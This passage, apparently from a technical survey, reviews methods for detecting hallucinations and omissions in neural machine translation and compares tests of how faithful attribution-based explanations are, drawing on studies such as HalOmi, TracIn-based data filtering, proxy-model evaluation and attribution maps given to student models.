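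They then trained the model to concentrate its attributions, by adding the entropy of the source attributions H to the usual loss:

L = L_translation + λH

A single gradient step replaced integrated gradients to save time. After training with the new loss, the supposed hallucinations had a BLEU score of 24.5 when translated back into Romanian and compared with the source, against 10.7 after the same amount of ordinary training. This suggests that the attribution pattern is more than a by-product of failure. But the score for good translations also rose, from 35.3 to 44.9, so the new loss may have improved translation generally rather than removed a specific cause of hallucination.

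### Eighteen translation directions

Most of this evidence comes from one or two language pairs. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) covers 18 translation directions. Professional translators annotated hallucinations and omissions in 144 to 197 translations per direction, produced by the multilingual model NLLB-200. Some of the languages, such as Yoruba and Kashmiri, have little training data.

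They used ALTI+ to find hallucinations by measuring, as before, how much of each output token came from the source. They also used it to find omissions by measuring how much each source token contributed to the output. The scores below are the proportion of translation pairs that a detector ranked in the right order of severity, averaged over the translation directions. Guessing would score 0.5.

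| Detector | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| ALTI+, source share of the output | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| ALTI+, use of the source tokens | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Unusual attention | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| LaBSE | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| XNLI | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Each version of ALTI+ was much better at detecting the failure it was designed for than the other failure. This is more informative than a single high score, because a general sign of bad translation would have detected both.

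The attention method compares a translation's attention with that of good translations. It detected hallucinations well in its original German–English test but performed close to chance here. Removing the end marker, which received about 75% of the attention weight in most heads, made little difference.

External measures depended more on the language than internal ones did. For both failures together, LaBSE's score fell from 0.83 for languages with plenty of data to 0.67 for those with little, and XNLI's fell from 0.79 to 0.52. Log-probability, an internal signal, barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67. But BLASER 2.0-QE, an external model built on sentence vectors for many languages, scored 0.85 and 0.79, higher than every internal signal in both groups. Internal signals are therefore most useful when no good external model covers the language. *OTTAWA* (2024) uses the same data to test detection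 by word alignment.

At the word level, ALTI+ detected both invented and missing content better than log-probability did, and combining the two methods worked better still. Log-probability tended to flag words near the beginning of a sentence, where the model is less certain anyway, while ALTI+ tended to flag the ends of words, which depend more on the prefix.

### Words that disappear

A source word that the translation omits should contribute little to it, so attribution might reveal which words are missing. He et al. tested this on 500 Chinese–English translations in which annotators had marked 553 under-translated words. They flagged the words with the lowest importance and calculated F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

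| Method | Lowest 5% flagged | Lowest 10% flagged | Lowest 15% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.058 | 0.077 | 0.119 |
| Erasing each word | 0.154 | 0.170 | 0.192 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.248 | 0.316 | 0.342 |

Integrated gradients did best, even though the erasure method used a reference translation to measure the damage from removing each word. The best F1 was still low. One likely reason is that some Chinese words need no English counterpart, and He and colleagues found that such words had less importance. These words can therefore look omitted even when the translation is correct.

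Tang, Rönchen and colleagues examined whether attention could reveal missing negation. They studied translation between English and German and between English and Chinese, in both directions. Annotators judged between 91.7% and 95.7% of negations correct, and omission was the most common error in three of the four directions. The attention analysis covered only Chinese and English.

In ordinary output, the attention a negation word received correlated only weakly, at most 0.23, with whether the system translated it. Correctly translated negation words had weights from 0.01 to 0.68, and most of the dropped ones fell in the same range. Dropped negation words did receive much less attention than the same words did when the researchers forced the model to write the reference translation, but users can't make this comparison because they don't have a reference.

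The researchers then calculated attention flow, the most that could pass from a source word to the decoder if the attention weights in all the layers were the capacities of pipes. Flow was similar for translated and dropped words, averaging 0.70 to 0.91, and its correlation with correct translation was at most 0.15. Tang and colleagues conclude that the information reached the decoder, which then failed to use it. That may be right, but attention flow doesn't include the vectors that the weights multiply, so a high flow doesn't establish that the negation itself reached the decoder.

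In an earlier example, relevance propagation ranked the Chinese word for "not" highest even though the system omitted it, which supports the same idea. A system might omit a word because the word contributes almost nothing or because other influences outweigh its contribution. A detector that looks for low contributions can find only the first kind of omission.

### Causes inside the model

Detectors indicate that something went wrong but not where. Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, used probes to try to locate the fault. They trained an English–German Transformer on news and tested it on TED talks. They labelled 652 of 7,883 translations as hallucinations because these shared almost no words with the reference. They then trained a probe for each encoder layer to predict the target words from that layer's vectors, using cross-attention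 to match the positions.

| Encoder level | Accuracy, all talks | Accuracy, labelled hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 39.0% | 28.6% |
| First layer | 38.0% | 28.4% |
| Sixth layer | 43.4% | 31.5% |

Most of the difference was already present in the embeddings, before the encoder had combined any words. Yan and colleagues conclude that weak embeddings are closely linked to hallucination. When they left cross-attention out of the probe, the gap in single-word BLEU grew from 7.3 points at the embeddings to 17.5 at the sixth layer. They infer that cross-attention partly makes up for errors in the encoder.

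The way they chose the hallucinations weakens this argument. A correct translation can share few words with a free or faulty reference, and a probe that must predict that reference's words will do badly whatever the state of the embeddings. Guerreiro and colleagues avoided this problem by using human annotators.

Yan and colleagues also identify cross-attention as the most affected part of the decoder, because removing it from a layer almost closed the accuracy gap between hallucinations and the full set. At the sixth decoder layer, the gap shrank from 12.7 points to 0.8. But accuracy on the full set also fell from 68.0% to 5.4%, so a gap of 12.7 points was no longer possible.

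### Causes in the training data

A fault inside the model may come from its training data. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) links hallucinations that follow small changes to the source with unusual training examples that the model memorised. It also shows that particular patterns of noise in the training data can produce detached and oscillatory hallucinations when the source is unaltered.

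Memorisation usually involves long passages rather than whole sentences. Guerreiro and colleagues found that only four of 44 distinct fully detached translations exactly matched a training sentence, but the others contained long passages that were frequent in the training data. They also switched off random units in the model to produce ten alternatives for each of 200 flagged translations, and chose among them with COMET-QE. The proportion of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and hallucinations fell by about two thirds, so most of them were evidently fragile. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to correct, as one would expect if the model had memorised parts of them.

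Noisy training data could also contribute to omissions. Tang, Rönchen and colleagues estimated that 17.4% of their Chinese–English training pairs had a negation word on only one side, often because a translator had expressed the negation in positive terms. A model might learn from such pairs to drop negation words. The estimate is rough, since the automatic method misclassified 30 of the 100 pairs they checked. They also didn't retrain the model without the mismatched pairs to test whether those pairs cause omissions.

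Influence functions try to trace one error to particular training examples. This is a behaviour-level explanation, but it names training sentences instead of source words. Lam, Hasler and Hieber (2022), in *Analyzing the Use of Influence Functions for Instance-Specific Data Filtering*, used a version called TracIn. For a translation z′ and a training example z, it calculates:

influence(z, z′) = (1/C) Σᵢ ∇Lᵢ(z′) · ∇Lᵢ(z)

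∇Lᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights at the i-th of C saved stages of training. If the gradients for z and z′ point the same way, a training step on z makes z′ more probable. Lam and colleagues divided by the gradients' lengths so that long sentences wouldn't automatically look influential.

They planted errors in German–English training data, such as translating "August" as "January", and checked how many of TracIn's highest-ranked examples contained the planted error. They also tried a contrastive version, which subtracts the gradient of a corrected translation from that of the faulty one. If the faulty translation's gradient is (5, 2) and the corrected one's is (5, −2), where the first number reflects the wording the two translations share, the difference is (0, 4), which leaves only the error. The table gives precision among the top 1% of examples, averaged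 over four planted errors.

| Gradient of | Source embeddings | Output layer | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty translation | 0.846 | 0.720 | 0.503 |
| Faulty minus corrected translation | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.987 |

The test was fairly easy. The researchers searched small subsets of the training data in which roughly a quarter of the examples contained the planted error, so even random selection would have found some of them. The contrastive version also needs someone to correct the translation first.

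In another test, they added 176,004 pairs whose "translation" was a copy of the German, and the model began to copy its input. Using the whole model's gradient and no correction, TracIn found these pairs with a precision of 0.994 in the top 10%, where random selection would have scored 0.37. The copied sentences shared little wording, so TracIn had detected similar behaviour rather than similar words. But the whole model's gradient worked best for copying, while the source embeddings' gradient had worked best for the planted words, so a user would have to know what kind of error to expect in order to choose between them.

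Lam and colleagues couldn't find a reliable rule for how many examples to remove. Influence dropped sharply within the first 50 examples, although hundreds or thousands contained each planted error. Cutting the list at its largest drop would have removed fewer than five examples on average. The scores also only measure how well TracIn finds planted examples. Showing that naturally noisy examples caused a particular hallucination would require removing them, retraining the model and translating the sentence again.

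### Applying the methods to language models

None of these experiments used a decoder-only LLM, so their scores may not apply to today's leading systems. Dale and colleagues annotated only translations from NLLB-200 for the HalOmi data, though ideally they would have included several kinds of model, including decoder-only ones.

External detectors should be the easiest to reuse, because they need only the source and the translation. Their scores could change, though, because an LLM may make subtler errors than those in these datasets. Log-probability can also be used with any model that exposes its probabilities, but training on preferences or rewards may change what a low value means.

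The source's share needs a new definition for LLMs, because they can also draw on the instruction, example translations and their own written reasoning. If that reasoning includes a draft translation based on the source, a low source share might mean only that the model drew on the draft. A detector would also have to trace the draft's contributions back to the source.

For LLMs, measures based on cross-attention would have to use alignment heads instead. Tracing errors to training data is also harder, because an LLM's ability to translate may come partly from non-parallel text.

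### Whether a good detector is a faithful explanation

LaBSE was among the best detectors of hallucinations, even though it uses no information from inside the translation model. Accuracy at detecting failures therefore doesn't measure faithfulness. An internal signal can also detect bad translations because it correlates with them, without describing what produced them.

One experiment on the 18 directions gives better evidence because the researchers created the fault themselves. They multiplied the output of every cross-attention layer by 0.3, which weakened the decoder's access to the source. On the resulting translations, ALTI+'s score for detecting hallucinations rose from 0.74 to 0.83, while log-probability's fell from 0.79 to 0.72. The order stayed the same when the researchers matched the two sets for type of failure. ALTI+ thus seems to respond to real detachment from the source,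 and its lower score on natural hallucinations may mean many of them have another cause.

The annotations describe only the text, so they can't show whether the model ignored the source. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their model was detached from the source when it produced the hallucinations. "The staff were very friendly and helpful" is unrelated to opening windows, but it sounds like a hotel review, and the German sentence is about moving into rooms. The source may well have prompted the model to write about hotels, and familiar phrases from the training data may have supplied the rest. To test this, a researcher could replace "Zimmer" (rooms) with "Büros" (offices) and translate again. If the new translation no longer mentioned friendly staff, the source had influenced the original translation, even though annotators rightly called it fully detached.

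## Tests that compare explanations for faithfulness

A detector can find bad translations without describing how the model produced them. To compare explanations for faithfulness, researchers need tests of what the model does when they change or withhold part of its input. Three studies have built such tests for translation to compare attribution methods, which give behaviour-level explanations, but they disagree about which method is best.

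### Changing the highest-ranked words

He and colleagues reasoned that if a method has found the words a translation depends on, changing those words should harm the translation more than changing other words. They ranked the source words of each test sentence by importance, changed between one and five of the top words, translated again, and measured how far BLEU fell. In the running example, integrated gradients ranked "always" first and "place" second, so the test would first change "always" alone, then both words.

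The tests deleted words, masked them by replacing their embeddings with zeros, or substituted other words of the same part of speech. They compared integrated gradients with choosing words at random, choosing content words, choosing frequent words, and using attention weights from the last layer of a Transformer.

In Chinese–English translation, changing the words selected by integrated gradients reduced quality the most under all three kinds of change. With five words changed, BLEU fell by over 4 points more than with random words. The lead over attention was about one point, so selecting by attention also captured many of the influential words. Selecting content words or frequent words was only slightly more effective than selecting words at random. Integrated gradients also led on an older recurrent network and in five other translation directions, although the researchers used only masking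 there.

He and colleagues used attention as a stand-in for Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's black-box method instead of running the method itself, so their result is only indirect evidence about black-box methods.

In a further comparison, they masked each word separately and ranked the words by how much BLEU fell. This erasure method beat integrated gradients when the test masked one word, which is unsurprising because erasure had chosen the word by nearly the same measurement. When the test masked two or more words, masking those chosen by integrated gradients lowered BLEU more. Erasing words one at a time evidently does not show which combination of words matters most.

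Lyu and colleagues object that all perturbation tests treat one kind of explanation, the effect of perturbing words, as the truth and score other explanations against it. The erasure result illustrates this problem. Masking also favours integrated gradients, because it replaces words with the same zero embeddings that make up the method's empty input. This can't fully explain the method's success, since integrated gradients also scored best in tests that deleted or substituted words.

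Another problem is that a sentence with five words missing may translate badly because it is no longer a normal sentence. Lyu and colleagues describe a remedy from computer vision called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), in which researchers also remove the top-ranked features from the training data and retrain the model. Retrained image classifiers still reached decent accuracy with 90% of their input features removed, so the larger losses in tests without retraining may have come from unfamiliar inputs. However, retraining produces a different model from the one being explained.

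He and colleagues also measured damage against human translations. If a source word causes the model to make a mistake, masking that word might raise BLEU, so an attribution method that correctly identifies it could do badly in the test. Comparing each new translation with the model's original translation would avoid this problem.

### Predicting the model's choice from a few words

Li and colleagues asked the opposite question: whether the top-ranked words are enough to predict what the translation model chose. They trained a second model, called a proxy, that sees only those words. An explanation method φ gets a better score if the best possible proxy disagrees less with the translation model:

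score(φ) = min_Q min_θ −E[log Q(f(c) | Wᵏ(c); θ)]

Here c is the context (the source sentence and the target prefix), and f(c) is the translation model's most probable next token. Wᵏ(c) contains the k highest-scoring source words and the k highest-scoring prefix words. Q is the proxy, θ is its weights, and E is the average over contexts. Lower test scores are better.

For "lieu" with k = 1, a method might select "place" from the English sentence and "eu" from the French prefix. The proxy then has to predict "lieu" from only these two words. A method that selected "It" and "Elle" would give the proxy little information for predicting "lieu".

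Nobody can search every possible proxy, so Li and colleagues trained a feed-forward network, a recurrent network and a self-attention network as proxies. They reported each proxy's perplexity on new sentences.

The table shows the results for German–English talks from the IWSLT data, with the self-attention proxy and k = 1. The recurrent model has no attention over its prefix, so its attention could not supply a prefix word.

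| Explanation method | Transformer | Recurrent model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction difference | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Gradient norm | 10.8 | 8.1 |
| Attention | 13.9 | – |
| Weighted gradient (gradient times input) | 119.5 | 154.9 |

A perplexity of 5.5 means that the proxy gave the Transformer's choices a geometric mean probability of about 0.18. For weighted gradients, the mean was only 0.008. The methods ranked the same in Chinese–English and French–English, on larger WMT datasets, and when the researchers selected more words. When they repeatedly sampled 1% of a Chinese–English test set, the self-attention proxy gave the same ranking 99.8% of the time.

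Li and colleagues also tried the test without a proxy, masking the words an explanation had not selected and running the translation model on the rest. Perplexity rose to 54.3 for prediction difference and 13,400 for weighted gradients. The ranking of the methods also varied between datasets. They trust this version less because the translation model had not been trained on incomplete sentences.

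A proxy is trained on fragments, so they are not unfamiliar inputs to it, but it may learn to rely on words that the translation model ignored. Suppose the model wrote "lieu" mainly because of "taken", but an explanation selected "place" instead. The explanation would still score well if "place" and "eu" were usually followed by "lieu" in the proxy's training data. The test therefore measures how well the selected words predict the model's choice, which is only indirect evidence that the model used them.

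The researchers' own analysis does not rule out this objection. They counted the distinct combinations of selected words and output token, and found 1.62 million for prediction difference, 1.97 million for attention and 2.62 million for weighted gradients. They suggest that prediction difference did best because its patterns recur more often. Recurring patterns are easier for a new model to learn, whether or not the original model relied on them.

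Prediction difference and gradients may have another advantage over attention. Both measure influence on the token the model chose, so the words they select could hint at that token, whereas attention weights don't depend on that choice. The advantage is probably small when a method selects only one word from each side, and weighted gradients came last despite having it.

The test did not cover integrated gradients, and it used weighted gradients without smoothing. Ding, Xu and Koehn had found that smoothing more than halved this method's alignment errors in a Transformer, so the score of 119.5 may be a poor guide to how the smoothed version would score.

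### How alignment error compares

Li and colleagues calculated the self-attention proxy's perplexity (PPL) and the alignment error rate (AER, in percent) on three test sets with human alignments. AER was the more common way to evaluate attribution methods for translation.

| Method | IWSLT Chinese–English PPL | AER | WMT Chinese–English PPL | AER | WMT German–English PPL | AER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
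| Prediction difference | 10.8 | 50.6 | 7.7 | 32.7 | 5.4 | 34.1 |
| Gradient norm | 19.0 | 52.9 | 16.5 | 49.3 | 15.1 | 48.1 |
| Attention | 30.8 | 55.0 | 27.3 | 42.1 | 17.0 | 48.7 |
| Weighted gradient | 180.9 | 79.2 | 263.5 | 79.2 | 194.7 | 73.5 |

The two measures rank the explanation methods in the same order on two of the sets. On WMT Chinese–English, they rank attention and the gradient norm in opposite orders. Attention's AER was 7 points lower, but the words it selected were much less useful to the proxy, possibly because the proxy's input also includes a word from the target prefix. AER covers only links to source words, so choosing an uninformative prefix word doesn't worsen a method's score.

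AER also skips target words that annotators didn't align with anything. These made up 7.8%, 4.7% and 9.2% of the target words in the three sets. For example, one English translation contains "as a result of", which corresponds to no particular word in the Chinese sentence. A model still has to generate these words, perhaps from the relation between two clauses or from the words it has already generated. AER doesn't measure how well a method explains such predictions, and even on aligned words it measures only plausibility.

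### Giving attribution maps to a student

In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested whether attribution maps from a trained teacher model could help an untrained student model translate. They reasoned that a map should help the student if it captures how the teacher's output depends on its input.

The teachers were Marian-MT (74 million parameters) and the multilingual model mBART (610 million). For each of three language pairs, students with nearly the same design as Marian-MT trained on 220,000 sentence pairs. They received the maps during both training and testing.

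The researchers inserted each map into the encoder's self-attention, before the softmax. They tried adding the map to the student's attention scores, multiplying the two, averaging them, and replacing the scores with the map. Multiplication usually worked best. For example, if the student's scores for two words were 2 and 1, and the map contained 0.5 and 1, multiplication would make both scores 1, giving the words equal weight.

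These are the BLEU scores for German–English with multiplication. In the last column, the student had to reproduce Marian-MT's own translations instead of human ones.

| Map | Marian-MT maps | mBART maps | Marian-MT maps, teacher's translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 26.1 | 54.6 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 51.4 | 74.2 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 39.0 | 75.4 |
| Gradient times activation, last encoder layer | 37.7 | 32.2 | 70.0 |
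| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 28.8 | 67.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 34.2 | 28.4 | 66.3 |
| Gradient size | 33.8 | 28.4 | 66.6 |
| Gradient times input | 33.7 | 28.2 | 66.5 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 24.9 | 59.7 |

DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference input, and GradientSHAP averages gradients over random reference inputs. Gradient times activation uses the same formula as gradient times input but applies it to the encoder's final vectors. It therefore assigns credit to positions whose vectors already combine information from several words.

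Attention and value zeroing gave the best results when the maps came from Marian-MT, but attention did worse when they came from mBART. In German–English, mBART's attention maps improved BLEU only when inserted by multiplication, while the other three ways of inserting them lowered it slightly. mBART gave high attention to the last source token for every target token, which resembles the use of the end marker described earlier.

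Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested whether any additional numbers would help the students. Random maps lowered German–English BLEU to 23.0, and nearly diagonal maps lowered it to 21.6. The real maps must therefore have contained useful information, though it could be about the answer as well as the teacher.

### Maps that give away the answer

Researchers compute each map from a finished target sentence, with one column per target token. A student that receives the map before translating can get information that an ordinary system would not have. For example, if the third column peaks at "always", the third French word is probably "toujours". The number of columns also indicates how long the translation should be.

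The size of the gains suggests that this leak matters. The maps came from the same human translations that the researchers used to calculate BLEU. With value-zeroing maps from mBART, a French–English student's score rose from 27.1 to 63.0 BLEU. Better general knowledge of translation seems unlikely to explain such a large improvement in a model trained on so little text.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and call their design an "oracle setting". They treat the scores as relative indicators of explanation quality, not as normal translation results. This is reasonable, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because some methods may leak more than others. Using the teacher's own translations doesn't remove the leak either, since the maps then come from the translations that the student has to reproduce.

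Lyu and colleagues describe a safer design that Pruthi and colleagues proposed for classification. In this design, students receive explanations during training but not testing. A translation student would have to apply whatever it had learned from the maps to new sentences, without a map that might reveal the answer.

Inserting maps into attention may also favour maps that look like attention. A follow-up experiment supports this concern. The researchers trained another Transformer, the Attributor, to reconstruct each method's maps from the source and target sentences. For every target token, they checked how many of the three highest-scoring source tokens the Attributor recovered. Across the methods, this overlap correlated with the student's BLEU score at 0.88 to 0.97.

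They conclude that a student benefits from maps it can imitate. The Attributor generates its maps with a form of cross-attention, so attention-like maps are probably easier for it to reproduce. An accurate map that looks less like attention could therefore score badly.

The ranking also depends on where in the student the map is applied. When the researchers multiplied the student's cross-attention scores by Marian-MT's maps in French–English, integrated gradients raised BLEU from 27.0 to 31.7, while value zeroing lowered it to 26.3 and attention to 19.9. Most maps lowered BLEU when applied to cross-attention, perhaps because their columns no longer matched the translation once the student's output diverged from the reference.

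The maps helped more in the encoder, which is odd because self-attention there relates source words to other source words, so a map from source to target has no obvious meaning. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that the encoder makes information about later target words available to the whole sequence. If so, the test partly rewards advance information about the translation.

### Why the rankings conflict

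Four pairs of attribution methods appear in two of the three tests. Attention beats gradient times input both times, but the results for the other three pairs differ between tests. The student results in this table are for Marian-MT's maps in the encoder.

| Comparison | Changing words | Proxy model | Student model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and attention | Integrated gradients better | Not compared | Attention better |
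| Gradient size and attention | Not compared | Gradient size better | Attention better |
| Gradient size and gradient times input | Not compared | Gradient size much better | Almost equal |
| Attention and gradient times input | Not compared | Attention better | Attention better |

The tests conflict partly because they use different criteria. If two source words supply the same information, changing only one of them may not damage the output, yet either may be enough for a proxy model to predict it. A student model can also benefit from information about word order that doesn't improve scores on the other two tests. These results can all be correct without showing which method is most faithful.

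Methods with similar names also differ between the two tests. In the proxy test, Li and colleagues kept the sign of gradient times input and selected the words with the highest totals, so a word with a large negative score could never be selected. In the student test, Nourbakhsh and colleagues took the length of each word's gradient vector, which removes the sign. This difference probably explains why gradient times input was far worse than gradient size in one study and almost equal to it in the other.

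The tests also computed integrated gradients and attention differently. For integrated gradients, He and colleagues added up the signed values and combined the scores for all target words into one importance score per source word. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used vector lengths and kept a separate column for each target token. For attention, the word-changing test used only the last layer and took the maximum, while the student test averaged all layers and heads.

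The translation models differed too. Li and colleagues used a two-layer Transformer for the IWSLT tests, while Marian-MT has six encoder and six decoder layers, and mBART has twelve of each. Changing the teacher from Marian-MT to mBART made attention fall well behind value zeroing, so results from one model don't transfer reliably to another.

No test compared prediction difference with value zeroing. The student test omitted prediction difference, and its researchers generally avoided perturbation methods because of the computation they require. The proxy test did not include value zeroing, which researchers introduced three years later. Attention ranked third in the proxy test but shared the lead in the student test when the maps came from Marian-MT.

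The proxy test seems to give the strongest evidence of the three. It uses the translation model's own choices, avoids unfamiliar inputs and reveals less of the answer than the student test. But like the word-changing test, it uses only the order of the scores. None of the three studies checked whether a score of 0.45 for "place" predicts how far the probability of "lieu" will fall.

### Scoring an internal explanation on the same test

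No published translation study seems to score a model-level explanation and a behaviour-level one on the same test. The closest examples come from sentiment classification. *CEBaB* (2022) provides restaurant reviews that people edited to change one aspect, such as the opinion of the food, while keeping the rest the same. An explanation method must estimate how much each edit changes a classifier's output.

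Suppose an edit makes the food sound bad instead of good, and the probability of a positive rating falls by 0.45, from 0.80 to 0.35. If the method estimated a fall of 0.30, its error would be 0.15. The benchmark scores explanations against the measured effect on the classifier, so the scores don't depend on whether the explanations look reasonable.

*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) describes a method that estimates the effect of changing an opinion in a review by finding a similar review with the new opinion and comparing the classifier's outputs. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) instead tests methods that erase a concept from a model's internal vectors, including INLP and LEACE. With a modified intervention, LEACE better predicted the direction of the changes but not their size, and the reverse was true of INLP. The modified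 methods occasionally beat the others in the benchmark.

These results show that internal and external evidence can be compared on one scale. They don't show which kind of explanation is more faithful, because an estimate of how one review's rating will change is a behaviour-level claim even if it comes from internal vectors. *CEBaB* also tests only changes to the text, so it doesn't measure whether an explanation correctly predicts the effect of removing an attention head.

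Another possible common measure is how much an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answers. Mayne and colleagues used this measure for self-explanations, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses it to compare two kinds of behaviour-level explanation, attributions put into words and reasons that the model wrote itself. Researchers could also give the observer a description of what a model's heads do. If the observer's predictions did not improve, though, the description might be accurate but too difficult to apply.

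Results for internal components also depend on the kind of intervention. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attribution scores for sparse autoencoder features with the effects of changing those features. The scores predicted the effects better than chance when the researchers inserted features, but not when they removed them.

### What a common test for translation would need

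Researchers could test every explanation the same way, by using it to predict the effects of interventions that played no part in producing it. Some interventions should change source words and others internal activations. Researchers could keep the target prefix fixed and measure the change in the logit of the model's original token, which would avoid relying on human translations.

Suppose one explanation attributes "lieu" mostly to the word "place", while in a model-level explanation a particular attention head supplies the nouns in idioms. Before running the model, the researcher converts both explanations into numerical predictions. The word scores don't cover the head, so in this example the researcher assumes they predict no change when the head is removed.

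| Intervention | Actual change in logit | Predicted from word scores | Predicted from the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "place" with "time" | −4.0 | −3.5 | −2.5 |
| Remove the head | −2.0 | 0.0 | −1.8 |

If the test contains equal numbers of the two interventions, the average error is 1.25 for the word scores and 0.85 for the head. If nine out of ten interventions change words, the average errors are 0.65 and 1.37, and the ranking reverses. A single score would therefore depend on the mix of interventions, which has nothing to do with either explanation. Reporting the errors separately for each kind of intervention would make this clear.

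*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes a statistical framework that makes such choices explicit. The researcher states which inputs and interventions the average covers and reports the average with a confidence interval. The interval remains valid even if the researcher checks results during the experiment or samples suspected failures more heavily, provided the calculation corrects for the uneven sampling.

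The test also needs to include the rule for turning an explanation into predictions. Lyu and colleagues consider it more rigorous to predict directly from the explanation than to train another model to do so, because that model could add information that isn't in the explanation. For word scores, the rule could be that removing a word lowers the logit by that word's score. A statement such as "this head handles idioms" would first need an estimated effect and a list of sentences it applies to.

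The interventions must also meet Madsen and colleagues' validity condition. For internal changes, this means that a component's activations must stay within the range observed for that component. For an ordinary translation system, normal words and activations copied from real sentences would therefore be safer than zero vectors.

A planted rule could provide a further check. Lyu and colleagues describe classification datasets in which the label depends only on whether the articles in a text are "the" or "a", so any model that succeeds must use the articles. The translation system trained to use informal French after "However" could serve as a similar test. Attribution should identify "However", and patching should identify components that carry its influence to the French pronoun. A method that passes this test might still fail on natural sentences, where the causes are less simple.

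Accurate predictions for a few components could still leave much of the translation unexplained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore treats completeness, or how much of the behaviour the identified components account for, as a separate measure. It also recommends checking whether findings hold under changes such as a new random seed or a paraphrased input. A head that explains "lieu" in one sentence but not in a close paraphrase would support a much narrower claim than one that handles idioms generally.

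Internal interventions are necessary because changing the input words can't distinguish every pair of mechanisms. For example, the two models of "take place" described earlier might respond identically to every change in the English sentence. In that case, only changing their internal activations could show which model an explanation describes.
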